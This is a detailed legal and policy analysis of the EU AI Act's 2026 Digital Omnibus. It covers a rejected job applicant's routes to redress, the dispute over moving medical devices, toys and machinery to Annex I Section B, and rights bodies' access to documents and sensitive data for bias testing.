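A more basic obstacle for Ines is that the directive protects consumers, and she is looking for work. A post on the legal blog Transformative Private Law argues that the directive does not fit workers and other people affected by algorithms outside a consumer relationship. If the same software had priced her car insurance, a consumer association might have sued for her. Instead, she would have to rely on a non-profit using the GDPR's separate rules on representation, or on a trade union or equality group that national law allows to support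 her discrimination claim. The post adds that an organisation seeking compensation under the GDPR needs a mandate from the people concerned, so somebody must first find the other rejected women.

### Product liability and the withdrawn directive

The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products, including software, without proof that they were careless. It also makes defects easier to prove. A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure, and if the manufacturer refuses to comply, the court must presume that the product is defective. Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* lists technical complexity and breaches of the AI Act's requirements as other grounds for a presumption. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

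Lazaro Cabrera and Maier complain that these rules help only after a claimant has gone to court. Someone who can't tell whether they have a case may never sue, or may settle for too little. The criticism is fair, but Ines could not use these rules anyway, because the directive covers death, injury, property damage and the loss or corruption of data, but not discrimination or lost wages on their own. Wachter (2024) criticised the EU's liability rules for focusing on material harm, which leaves out bias and many financial losses.

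CDT Europe is less precise about mental health, writing that compensation for non-material harm is up to the member states, despite the effects AI can have on privacy and mental health. That is right for distress, but the directive itself covers medically recognised psychological damage. Cleary Gottlieb's *EU product liability reform* lists psychological harm among the additions, and explains that the old law still governs products marketed before 9 December 2026. If the rejection led to diagnosed depression, Ines could in theory sue the software company, but she would have to convince a court that a defective ranking had caused her illness.

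She could not use the directive against the supermarket merely for using the tool. CDT Europe and other groups had made this point a year earlier in CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025), which called the deployer "the obvious point of contact" for someone who has been harmed.

The withdrawn proposal was the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had put forward in September 2022. The Commission gave a victim of discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of someone it would help. A person in Ines's position could have asked the supermarket or the software company for evidence about a high-risk system. If refused, she could have asked a court to order its disclosure before she decided whether to sue. In some cases the court would also have presumed that the company's fault had led to the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission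 announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Euronews (2025) reported that members of Parliament were divided.

Lazaro Cabrera and Maier treat this as the clearest failure of the assumption behind the AI Act, whose drafters had expected a liability law to follow. They are right about this, but the proposed law was limited. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, while the 2025 letter asked for new rules that would at least include liability without fault. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, a July 2025 study for Parliament also found neither liability directive sufficient for high-risk AI and recommended strict liability designed for such systems.

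### How documentation could help a claimant

Ines can probably find out how the tool treated her, but not how it treated women in general, at least until she sues. If the test reports in the software company's technical documentation showed that women with career breaks scored lower than equally qualified men, they would give her much of the evidence that the other laws leave her to find herself.

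Lazaro Cabrera and Maier say little about this connection beyond writing that the documentation and registration duties "can be of added value". They do not explain how a claimant would get the documents, and the Act does not let her request them. A market surveillance authority can request them, as can a rights body with powers under Article 77, such as an equality body. A court could order disclosure if national procedure allows it. The tool's entry in the public database would also help her lawyer, but much less than a test report would.

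The fourth step of the argument holds, but less directly than the article suggests. The fifth holds too, because no court can order a company to hand over a test that it never ran. By this reasoning, postponing the high-risk rules is the most damaging part of the Omnibus, since for sixteen more months the maker of a hiring tool has no duty under the Act to produce the test reports. The shorter registration entry removes only a few lines, and the simplified paperwork for small mid-caps affects a limited group of companies. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier ask for high-risk safeguards to apply promptly, but only in their closing recommendations, and they never connect the delay to claimants' lack of evidence.

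### Complaints about the bill and complaints about the Act

Most of the article is about the 2024 Act and related laws. The weak complaint procedure, the narrow right to an explanation and the absence of other ways to go to court all date from 2024. In November 2023, Equinet and ENNHRI, the networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions, had already used *Ensuring strong equality and fundamental rights safeguards in the EU AI Act* to ask legislators for individual and collective redress, including in public interest cases.

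Lazaro Cabrera and Maier had fewer objections to the Omnibus itself. They objected that more companies would qualify for simplified compliance and that registration entries for self-exempted systems would omit key information. They also wanted stronger safeguards for sensitive data, and they warned that excluding some products and internal business applications from the Act would leave people unprotected. Their last objection was that the bill missed an opportunity to improve redress. If Parliament had rejected the Omnibus, Ines would have had the same two rights under Articles 85 and 86, though she might have been able to use the second sooner.

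This makes the headline slightly misleading. The bill left the Act's weak provisions on remedies unchanged, but it postponed duties that could have compensated for some of that weakness.

### Replies to the argument

The simplest reply, found in Recital 170, is that new remedies would duplicate old ones. This is partly right. Ines already has a right to compensation for sex discrimination, and a second right under the AI Act to compensation for the same rejection would add little if she could prove neither claim. The two rights to an explanation also overlap, which is why Article 86 gives way to the GDPR. But no existing law reliably gives her the comparison between men and women before she sues. A right to see relevant test results at that stage would not duplicate existing law, and CDT Europe would have had a stronger case if it had asked for that first.

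The Dutch law professor Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius recommends strictly enforcing equality law, data protection law and the AI Act in the short term, and thinks new rules may be needed later. He considers the current ban on indirect discrimination nuanced but vague. Authorities would need staff for strict enforcement, as Lazaro Cabrera and Maier acknowledge.

Companies can object that making claims easier means more lawsuits, including weak ones, and that a small software firm might settle a weak claim because fighting it would cost more. A plausibility test like the one in the withdrawn directive would filter out some weak claims. The signatories of the 2025 letter answered that liability rules add no paperwork before a sale, because they apply only when somebody suffers harm. That is formally correct, but a cautious firm would still buy insurance and keep more records.

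The cost of suing also deters most people who only suspect that a selection was unfair. German law caps compensation at three months' pay for an applicant who would not have got the job even in a fair selection. In the labour courts of first instance, each side pays its own lawyer, whoever wins. If the accounting post paid €3,500 a month, Ines could receive at most €10,500, less her lawyer's fee and the cost of any expert who examined the tool.

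Another reply is that member states set most of the procedure, including how courts order disclosure, who pays and how complaints proceed, and could improve it without waiting for the EU. But they have had this freedom for years and have used it unevenly. The 2025 letter argued that people in some countries therefore have a better chance of compensation than people in others, even when the same company sold the same tool in both.

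Finally, the Omnibus was not supposed to add rights. In its recitals, the European Parliament and Council describe "targeted amendments" that address implementation problems without reducing protection. A simplification bill is an odd place to rewrite the law on remedies, and doing so could have delayed an agreement that both institutions wanted before August. Yet Parliament did use the bill to add other measures, including a ban on "nudifier" apps and a duty on model suppliers. CDT Europe was also not alone in wanting to address liability this way. In 2025, Axel Voss of the EPP and Brando Benifei of the Socialists and Democrats had asked the Commission to include an updated AI Liability Directive in its digital simplification package, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*, but the Commission left it out.

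## March and April 2026: the dispute over AI in medical devices, toys and machinery

On 26 March, as part of its position on the AI Omnibus, Parliament adopted a change that would have moved medical devices, toys, machinery and other products from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, where almost none of the Act applies directly. CDT Europe's warning about excluding products from the Act concerned this change. Doctors, hospitals, consumer groups and certification companies called the change a loophole. Manufacturers, who had asked for it, insisted that only the procedure would change. Parliament's text does not fully support either side.

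### What separates Section A from Section B

Article 6(1) sets the same test in both sections for whether a product's AI counts as high-risk. The product's section determines which duties then apply.

Section A lists the laws on machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment, medical devices, laboratory tests and several other products. Makers of high-risk AI in these products must meet the AI Act's requirements directly, just as the maker of a hiring tool must. Two provisions are supposed to prevent duplication. Article 8(2) lets a manufacturer include the AI Act's testing and documentation in the paperwork its sectoral law already requires. Under Article 43(3), the manufacturer follows the sectoral law's assessment procedure, which also covers the AI Act's requirements.

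Section B covers cars, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment, among others. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in these products from nearly all of the Act. Under the 2024 text, only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109, the Commission's duty to review the Act under Article 112 and, on one condition, the rules on sandboxes apply. Articles 102 to 109 amend the sectoral laws so that the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under them. Until the Commission does so, a company that makes the AI in a car's emergency brakes has no obligations under the Act's high-risk requirements.

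### What Parliament voted for

The European Parliament deleted Section A and added thirteen laws to Section B. It also gave the Commission twelve new powers to adopt delegated acts, which are detailed rules that Parliament and the Council can block but not amend. The numbers differ because the thirteen laws include both the 2006 Machinery Directive and the 2023 regulation that replaces it.

These powers would have let the Commission adapt each product law's safety requirements to AI. Parliament did not require the Commission to use them and set no deadline, but it barred the Commission from going beyond what the AI Act already requires.

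All twelve of Parliament's provisions also stated that, for high-risk AI, the "relevant requirements" of Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act "shall be deemed to constitute essential health and safety requirements" under the product law. These requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight and accuracy. Without this sentence, they would have stopped applying to these products until the Commission acted. Because the sentence did not depend on a delegated act, the most natural reading is that makers of AI medical devices would have had to meet the requirements through device law as soon as the high-risk regime began. Articles 102 to 109 contain no equivalent for cars and aircraft, so Parliament's version of Section B was stricter than the existing one.

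But the clause was poorly drafted. The Medical Devices Regulation has no "essential health and safety requirements". Its list is titled "general safety and performance requirements", a term Parliament used correctly one sentence earlier. A manufacturer could have argued that the clause attached the AI rules to a category that doesn't exist in device law, or disputed which requirements were "relevant". Five of the twelve laws, including the one on radio equipment, are directives, which normally bind companies only after each government has written them into national law.

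Parliament justified the move in a recital, arguing that parallel rules could raise costs and create legal uncertainty without additional benefits for health, safety or fundamental rights. But in its official summary of the vote, it wrote that obligations under the AI Act "can be less stringent" for products that sectoral laws already regulate. That is hard to reconcile with the manufacturers' assurance that nothing of substance would change.

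### An AI diagnostic tool, duty by duty

Software that reads chest X-rays and flags possible tumours for a hospital radiologist, for example, is itself a medical device. Because doctors use its output for diagnosis, the Medical Devices Regulation requires a notified body, an independent assessor, to approve it before sale. That makes it high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. The last column of this table assumes that Parliament's clause would have worked as intended.

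| Duty | AI Act | Medical Devices Regulation | Under Parliament's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Risks to health and safety, weighed against clinical benefit | Both |
| Training data | Relevant, representative, examined for bias | No explicit rule; clinical evidence must support safety and performance | Both |
| Documentation | Includes data sources and results for particular groups | Includes design, risk analysis, tests and clinical evaluation | Both |
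| Automatic logs | Required | No general rule | AI Act rule stays |
| Instructions | Accuracy, known limits and, when appropriate, results for specific groups | Intended use, performance and remaining risks | Both |
| Human oversight | Users must be able to understand, overrule and stop the tool | Design must reduce user error | Both |
| Accuracy and security | Appropriate accuracy; resistance to manipulated data and inputs | Reliable performance; protection against unauthorised access | Both |
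| Quality management | Required | Required | Device law only |
| Monitoring after sale | Required | Required, with reports of serious incidents | Device law only |
| Outside assessment | By a notified body that has met AI Act criteria | By a notified body for devices | Device law only |
| Hospital's duties | Follow instructions, assign competent staff, monitor, keep logs | Nothing comparable | None |
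| Complaints | Anyone may complain to the AI Act's authority | Patients can report incidents | Device law only |

The two laws overlap a good deal. A device manufacturer already has a quality management system, manages risks throughout the product's life and tracks its performance after sale. The 2024 Act takes account of this, for example by limiting reports of serious incidents with medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights, because device law covers the rest. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) page presents joint guidance that officials published in June 2025 on how the laws fit together. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), manufacturers can build the AI Act's controls into their existing quality system, documentation, assessment and monitoring, as long as they still fully meet both sets of requirements.

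The AI Act adds most to device law in its rules on data. If the X-ray tool misses more tumours in women, a clinical evaluation will reveal this only if the manufacturer tested enough women and reported their results separately. Article 10 requires the manufacturer to look for the problem earlier, in the images used to train the tool. Device law also has no close counterpart to the Act's logging rule. Without logs, an investigator may be unable to reconstruct what the tool showed the radiologist on a particular day.

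The fundamental rights impact assessment and the right to an explanation were not at stake, because they apply only to Annex III systems. Even under the 2024 Act, a patient whose tumour an AI tool missed could not have relied on them.

### The medical objections

Eight days before the committee vote, the Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME) and the European Hospital and Healthcare Federation (HOPE) asked legislators to keep medical devices fully under the AI Act. They argued in their *Open letter to safeguard safe, transparent, and accountable AI for Medical Devices* (2026) that the device regulations "were not designed for adaptive, data-driven systems". They listed risks that the regulations do not explicitly address, such as bias, unrepresentative data and models whose performance declines over time.

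The comparison above supports them on data and logging, but less on declining performance, which a manufacturer should notice through the monitoring that device law already requires. The AI Act also specifies what a notified body must examine in an AI device. Without those requirements, they wrote, the capacity to certify such devices would depend on how each notified body chose to work. They argued that poor certification would keep doctors and hospitals, the customers for these devices, slow to adopt AI.

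CPME and HOPE wrote that the same notified bodies would handle both laws, so the AI Act's requirements would fit into existing procedures. The Act is supposed to work this way, but a notified body for medical devices may check AI requirements only after an authority has confirmed that it meets certain criteria in the Act. The manufacturers pointed out that many of these bodies had no plans to seek this confirmation.

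On 24 March, two days before the plenary vote, three academics made the fullest case against the amendment in Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*. They wrote that medical AI would keep the label "high-risk" but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. Safeguards would depend on future delegated acts and standards, with no guarantee of their timing or scope.

The critics were right that Parliament guaranteed no delegated acts. But under the text adopted two days later, the clause on essential requirements would have carried over seven of the duties in the table even without such acts. The objection therefore holds for details, such as how much data on which groups of patients is enough, but would hold for the basic duties only if a court had found the clause ineffective. Health Action International also called for safeguards "now". Rejecting the amendment would not have achieved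 that, because Parliament, the Council and the Commission had all accepted that the rules for devices might start as late as August 2028.

The academics' argument about hospitals is stronger. They wrote that many risks arise when clinicians use a device, while the device regulations mostly bind manufacturers. Under the AI Act, the hospital with the X-ray tool must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its performance and suspend its use if it appears dangerous. These duties are in Section 3 of the high-risk chapter, and Parliament's clause carried over only Section 2. It is not clear that a delegated act under the new powers could have restored them, because those powers concern the safety requirements for products. Hospitals would still have had duties under national health law and negligence law, but not the AI Act's EU-wide ones.

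Factories would have been in the same position. Article 26 requires a manufacturer that installs an industrial robot with an AI safety system to tell its workers and their representatives about it. The German Trade Union Confederation warned Germany's labour minister on 23 March that people who work alongside machines would lose protection, according to DigitalEurope's *Q&A* (2026), the technology industry association's 9 April response to its critics. DigitalEurope replied that the Act's requirements would continue to apply through sectoral law. That is a fair answer about the robot's design, but it does not cover the employer's duty to inform workers.

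### Toys and smartwatches

On the day of the plenary vote, the consumer organisation BEUC responded with *Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed* (2026). BEUC welcomed Parliament's decision to keep public registration and, more cautiously, the new ban on sexually explicit deepfakes. But it warned that AI in products "from children's toys and smartwatches to medical devices" could escape essential rules, because Parliament would no longer consider these systems high-risk.

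That misdescribes the amendment, which would have changed the duties for high-risk products. Article 6(1) would still have classified the same kinds of product as high-risk, although Parliament also wanted to narrow what counts as a safety component.

BEUC's examples also make the loss look wider than it was likely to be. Step-counting software is hardly a safety component, so most smartwatches would have stayed outside the high-risk class whichever section applied. But a watch that detects irregular heart rhythms may count as a medical device. A talking teddy bear is harder to classify. Its chatbot could say something harmful to a child, but the Act makes a toy high-risk only if the AI is a safety component or is itself the toy, and if the toy also needs an outside assessment. Few AI toys are likely to meet both conditions.

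For toys that do meet them, Parliament left a gap that the critics did not mention. It put the clause on AI requirements into the 2025 Toy Safety Regulation, whose safety requirements apply from August 2030, but the high-risk rules for products were to start in August 2028. During the two years in between, toymakers would still have followed the 2009 Toy Safety Directive, which Parliament moved to Section B without adding any AI requirements.

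The wording of the amended Article 2(2) also clearly excluded high-risk products from every part of the Act that the article did not name, including the bans in Article 5 and the transparency duties in Article 50. A high-risk talking toy would therefore not have had to disclose that it was an AI system, although a harmless one would. Parliament probably didn't intend this, and consumer law might have filled some of the gap.

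### The joint letter and its signatories

On 8 April, 32 organisations and two individuals wrote to the negotiators asking them to keep Section A (*Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, published by HOPE, 2026). The signatories included BEUC, EDRi, Access Now, CDT Europe, CPME and Health Action International. They said legislators would otherwise have to amend "around twelve" laws to restore AI requirements sector by sector, and that the result would be more complicated than the system it replaced.

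The count of twelve amendments is right, but Parliament had already written them into the same bill. That would have left the Commission to adapt common requirements to twelve kinds of product. The worry about fragmentation is reasonable to that extent, because a rule on representative data could have come to mean one thing for lifts and another for medical devices. Such differences would sometimes be sensible, since a lift and a cancer detector fail in different ways, but they would be less convenient for a company that sells the same vision software to makers of both.

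Three of the signatories, TÜV Verband, TÜV AI.Lab and TIC Council, represent or belong to the testing and certification industry, which had money at stake. The letter openly listed conformity assessment bodies among its supporters. DigitalEurope argued that keeping Section A would guarantee the industry a stream of compulsory assessments. That argument was reasonable for machinery and some other products. Where a sectoral law lets manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards, Article 43(3) preserves that option only if they also follow standards covering all the AI Act's requirements. Those standards did not exist yet, so more manufacturers would have needed to hire an assessor.

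The certifiers had less to gain in the case of the X-ray tool, which would need a notified body in either section. Their commercial interest is a reason to check their evidence, especially the empirical claims. According to DigitalEurope, TÜV AI.Lab had found that eleven of twelve sectoral laws contained no AI-specific requirements, and TIC Council predicted a regulatory vacuum of five to ten years. TÜV AI.Lab's finding describes the laws before Parliament's amendment. TIC Council's prediction assumes that the vacuum would last until new sectoral rules were complete, which leaves out the clause that applied the AI Act's requirements in the meantime. The doctors' objection about hospitals doesn't depend on the certifiers' evidence.

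### The manufacturers' case

Industry had set out its demands on 12 March in DigitalEurope's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), signed by 48 associations for sectors from cars and medical technology to machine tools. They complained of a "double or even triple layer of regulation" and asked legislators to move products already covered by safety laws to Section B.

They were also unhappy with the process. They wanted the Commission to propose the postponement as a separate bill, as it had done in February 2025 for corporate sustainability rules. Parliament approved that earlier postponement on 3 April 2025. A separate bill would have let the negotiators argue about Annex I without the pressure of the August deadline. The Commission did not propose one, and the deadline put pressure on both sides.

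Support for a more sector-specific approach also came from outside these associations. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief based on interviews and a focus group, recommended this approach to prevent double regulation and also called for clearer rules and fewer loopholes.

The most familiar complaint was that one product would need two certifications. In its April reply, DigitalEurope wrote that a maker of robots or medical devices must run two separate assessment procedures that "cannot be merged into one". Later in the same reply, it correctly explained that Article 43(3) makes the AI Act's requirements part of the sectoral assessment and lets one notified body check both. The law therefore provides for a single procedure that covers more requirements.

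That procedure may not be available in practice. DigitalEurope cited a report by Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, that only about 20 of 44 medical device assessors planned to seek designation under the AI Act. A manufacturer whose assessor did not would have to switch to another or hire a second. The 20 may include the largest firms and so cover a disproportionately large share of the market, but a shortage was likely. DigitalEurope noted that certification times had roughly doubled, to between 12 and 24 months, when the current device regulations replaced the old directives.

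Parliament would have relieved the shortage of assessors by removing the AI Act's check on their competence. The X-ray tool would still have had to meet the data and oversight rules, but the people verifying this might have had no proven expertise in machine learning. Legislators could instead have made designation faster. The Commission's original bill let assessors apply once for designation under both laws where sectoral law allowed it, but Parliament deleted that provision along with Section A.

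Manufacturers also complained about conflicting definitions, a complaint that was partly justified. The AI Act's test is whether an update is a "substantial modification", while device law uses the term "significant change". Retraining an X-ray tool on new images could therefore count as one but not the other. This is a nuisance that official guidance can only partly fix.

A competent manufacturer can satisfy the risk rules in both the AI Act and device law, although their wording differs. DigitalEurope wrote that nobody can do both, because the AI Act requires manufacturers to reduce risk as far as technically feasible, whereas device law accepts risks that clinical benefits justify. But Article 9 of the AI Act also accepts remaining risks if they are acceptable overall, and it lets companies combine its risk process with the one in their sectoral law. Device law also requires manufacturers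 to reduce risks as far as possible without harming the balance of benefits and risks.

DigitalEurope claimed that the change was purely procedural and that industry was not asking to eliminate any conformity assessment. But it also wrote that, once sector-specific standards existed, manufacturers "could rely on self-assessment" and compliance costs "would drop dramatically". Self-assessed products would no longer undergo an outside check, which may be a defensible way to save money but is more than a procedural change.

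### The cost figures

The March statement said that complying with the rules for a high-risk system would initially cost an SME up to €319,000, plus up to €150,000 a year, and attributed these figures to the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. According to dotmagazine (2025), setting up a quality management system for the AI Act costs between €193,000 and €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year. The similarity suggests that most of the €319,000 is the cost of creating such a system. Medical device manufacturers must already have one, so the figure is a poor guide to what the AI Act would add to costs for the companies the statement was defending.

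A second figure, €600,000, comes from a study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. Interviews like these can show why companies find standards difficult, but not the average cost for small manufacturers.

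In a footnote, DigitalEurope listed the costs it added to the Commission's estimate: about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, more than €200,000 for outside certification, and 10–20% of managers' time. Adding the first two to the Commission's €319,000 gives €619,000, so DigitalEurope appears to have counted a recurring salary as a start-up cost. It also treated certification as an entirely new cost, although makers of most high-risk devices already pay a notified body.

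The stated origin of the €600,000 figure then changed. In March the associations contrasted it with the Commission's lower estimate. On 9 April DigitalEurope applied it to a company with 50 employees and wrote that the numbers were "based on Commission methodology".

That reply also contained the largest figure specific to the AI Act, a cost of €31 billion over five years for 2.2 million European manufacturers. That averages roughly €2,800 per manufacturer per year, but few manufacturers make high-risk AI, so the average understates the cost to those that do. If each affected company spent €600,000 at the start and €150,000 in each of five years, the total would imply about 23,000 companies. The assumptions in the Commission's staff document lead to about 7,400 companies with high-risk systems of any kind, including hiring tools, although that count excludes firms with fewer than ten employees.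 The annual cost of €6.2 billion is at least ten times the €200–600 million that the Commission's original assessment gave for all providers of high-risk AI.

Even if correct, the €31 billion figure does not measure what Parliament's amendment would save. DigitalEurope said the figure reflected the burden of the "dual-track system", but also promised that all the Act's high-risk obligations would remain. Manufacturers would then still have to check their data, build in human oversight and keep logs. The amendment could save only the cost of duplication, which DigitalEurope did not estimate. Saving most of the €31 billion would require removing many of the obligations.

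The statement's broadest figure, €500 billion a year for regulatory compliance, has little relevance to the question. DigitalEurope calculated it by scaling up a 2014 estimate for the whole EU economy, so it covers all kinds of regulation, including tax forms and food labels.

### The Commission's other bill

On 16 December 2025, four weeks after publishing the AI Omnibus, the European Commission proposed a separate reform of medical device law. Its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would also amend Annex I of the AI Act by moving the two device regulations from Section A to Section B. Parliament later wanted to do the same for all Section A products.

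The Commission's own proposals now conflicted. In November it had offered changes to help device assessors check AI under Section A, including 18 months to apply for designation under the AI Act. In December it proposed taking devices out of that section. Baker McKenzie's *Medical device AI in limbo* (2026) describes the conflict as the biggest headache in the EU's end-of-year proposals. Industry used the December proposal to attack the November one. DigitalEurope's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) cited it in February as confirmation that AI requirements belonged in sectoral law, and asked for the same treatment for comparable products. The December proposal also weakened any objection the Commission might make to Parliament's amendment.

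The Commission's version was weaker than Parliament's on binding requirements. The law firm Gleiss Lutz writes in *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* that the AI Act's substantive requirements would no longer apply to medical devices. A new Article 5(8) of the Medical Devices Regulation would only oblige the Commission to take them into account when it adopted further rules. The firm mentions no clause like Parliament's that would apply the requirements in the meantime. Health Action International's objection about future rules was overstated for Parliament's amendment, but it fits the Commission's bill well. Until the Commission adopted such rules, nothing in EU law would explicitly require the maker of the X-ray tool to examine its training data for bias.

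The Commission was more careful about notified bodies. Those that assess high-risk AI devices would still have to meet several of the AI Act's criteria for assessors. This would preserve some expertise, but it would also leave in place some of the shortage that manufacturers complained about.

The bill could also take devices out of the high-risk class by lowering their medical risk class. Most diagnostic software now needs an outside assessment by a notified body. Gleiss Lutz explains that under the Commission's proposal, medical software would generally fall into class I, the lowest risk class, unless one of several exceptions put it higher. Class I software normally doesn't need an outside assessment, and without one, Article 6(1) does not make a device high-risk. The X-ray tool would probably stay in a higher class because a missed tumour is serious. A tool for minor skin complaints might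 drop to class I, although Gleiss Lutz thinks the exceptions are so broad that few products would move down.

Whichever section applied, the same bill would loosen some of the device rules that Section B relies on. Certificates could last indefinitely, subject to periodic reviews, instead of five years. Manufacturers of higher-risk devices would update their safety reports every two years instead of annually. They would have 30 days rather than 15 to report serious incidents that involve no death, serious deterioration in health or threat to public health. Gleiss Lutz welcomed the reform as a relief for manufacturers. The changes make it harder to argue that device law is strict enough to take the AI Act's place, though some of them may well be sensible.

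This bill was separate from the AI Omnibus, so defeating Parliament's amendment could not settle the question for medical devices. The final Omnibus left medical devices in Section A and made special arrangements for machinery. But in July 2026, doctors, pharmacists, hospitals and consumer groups wrote to the institutions again in CPME's *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026).

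## March and April 2026: objections on rights bodies, sensitive data and staff training

Parliament's plan for product laws drew the most attention that spring, but public authorities were more worried about four other changes in the bill. These covered how rights bodies obtain documents, when companies may use sensitive data to look for bias, who has to train staff, and which firms qualify for lighter duties.

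Two documents contain most of the arguments against these changes. On 20 January, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). On 12 March, Equinet and ENNHRI, the networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions, issued a joint statement that drew on the experience of more than 60 national authorities. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) forwarded the statement to the Dutch Senate the next day, as an addition to its *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026).

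Neither document called for legislators to reject the bill. The EDPB and EDPS supported its general aim and accepted that some reasons for the delay might be "at least partially objective". They asked, however, whether certain duties, such as those on transparency, could start on time. They also opposed ending the registration duty, partly because the public entry would let a potential buyer, such as an employer considering an exempted hiring tool, check the provider's reasoning before buying. The February letter had not stressed this reason.

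### How rights bodies get documents

Under the 2024 wording on the European Commission's *Article 77* page, a rights body may request any documentation that a provider or deployer has created or keeps under the AI Act, if it needs it to do its job. The documents must be in accessible language and format. The rights body must inform the market surveillance authority of its request but does not need permission. The power covers only Annex III systems.

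Equality bodies have the most to gain from this. In *Article 77. Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights*, Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler (2025) point out that data protection authorities already have extensive investigatory powers under EU law, but the older equality directives specify none for equality bodies.

The Commission proposed that rights bodies should get documents from the market surveillance authority instead of directly from companies and deployers. The authority would have to grant access, subject to conditions, and the authority and rights bodies would have to help each other.

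Suppose a police force uses software to estimate how likely suspects are to reoffend, and a Roma organisation complains to the national equality body that Roma men get unfairly high scores. Under the 2024 rule, the equality body writes to the software company for its technical documentation, including test results for particular groups, and to the police for their fundamental rights impact assessment and logs. It also tells the market surveillance authority what it has requested. If the documents don't show whether the scores are unfair, the equality body can ask that authority to organise a technical test and must be closely involved in it.

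Under the Commission's proposal, the equality body would send its request for documents to the market surveillance authority. The authority would check its own files, obtain any missing documents from the company or the police, and pass them on. The equality body could no longer use the AI Act to demand documents directly from the police, and the proposal set no deadline for the authority to deliver them. The procedure for tests would stay the same.

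Equinet and ENNHRI predicted that rights bodies would face delays, receive filtered information and depend on another authority's capacity and willingness to act. They also objected that the conditions on access were unclear. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission had similarly warned in its *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025) that the market surveillance authority would become a gatekeeper. In countries that had not yet named their market surveillance authorities, rights bodies would not have known where to send a request.

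The worry about willingness is weaker in the police example because the equality body would not depend on the interior ministry to investigate the ministry's own police. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler explain that the market surveillance authority for police systems must be a data protection authority or another body designated under the same conditions. But data protection officials might not see why an equality body needs error rates for Roma suspects, and if they were busy the request could wait for months.

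The EDPB and EDPS welcomed a central contact point because it could spare companies paperwork, but warned that making it the only route for requests might cause other inefficiencies. They suggested that the market surveillance authority forward requests and documents without undue delay and have no say in whether a request was necessary or proportionate.

The argument about paperwork has some merit. Ireland had designated nine rights bodies, each of which could have written separately to the same company. IHREC was itself concerned about duplicate requests and recommended a national gateway for notifications and cooperation, which would help rights bodies coordinate while leaving them free to approach companies directly.

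Closer cooperation could also help rights bodies learn about AI systems registered in the restricted parts of the EU database. IHREC noted that rights bodies have no direct access to those parts, so an equality body may not know which software the police use, while the market surveillance authority can look it up. Equinet and ENNHRI were wary of a binding duty of mutual assistance because it might strain their members' budgets and compromise their independence. They preferred to put it in a recital.

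The proposal also had the advantage of dropping the limit to Annex III systems, which IHREC welcomed but the joint statement does not mention. A rights body could then have asked about the X-ray tool, for example, if it suspected that the tool worked less well for patients from an ethnic minority.

Equinet and ENNHRI argued that the restriction could conflict with a 2024 directive that requires governments to give equality bodies effective access to the information they need to investigate discrimination. The conflict may be less direct than they suggest, because amending the AI Act would not repeal that directive. An equality body with strong powers under national law could still approach the police directly, so the loss would be greatest in countries where those powers are weak. The final law kept the route through market surveillance authorities but, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's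 *Article 77*, left rights bodies' existing powers and independence intact.

Under either version, the equality body in this example might wait years for useful documents. Article 77 covers only documents that the AI Act requires, and the maker of police software already on the market in December 2027 may not have to write most of them until August 2030.

### Why a search for bias may need sensitive data

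The GDPR generally prohibits companies from processing special categories of personal data, which include ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Testing Ines's suspicion about career breaks and women would therefore require no special permission, but a suspicion about ethnicity would be harder to test.

Imagine that 1,000 people apply for jobs through the CV-screening tool and 300 of them fully meet the requirements. The results might look like this:

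| Group | Applicants | Fully qualified | Qualified and shortlisted | Share of qualified applicants shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic majority | 800 | 240 | 168 | 70% |
| Ethnic minority | 200 | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 300 | 183 | 61% |

A company that doesn't know anyone's ethnicity sees only the last row, which looks unremarkable. The first two rows show that a qualified applicant from the majority is almost three times as likely to be shortlisted as one from the minority. Deleting ethnicity from the CVs would not solve the problem, because the tool might be reacting to foreign degrees, postcodes or languages. To correct the bias, the company would have to find its cause, change the tool and compare the two groups again.

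Article 10(5) of the 2024 Act allows only providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, and only where this is "strictly necessary". They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

The Commission wanted to extend this permission to providers and deployers of every AI system and model. A bank could then check whether its fraud detection software, which is not high-risk, disproportionately blocks payments by an ethnic minority. The supermarket could also run its own check on the hiring tool instead of relying on the software company's.

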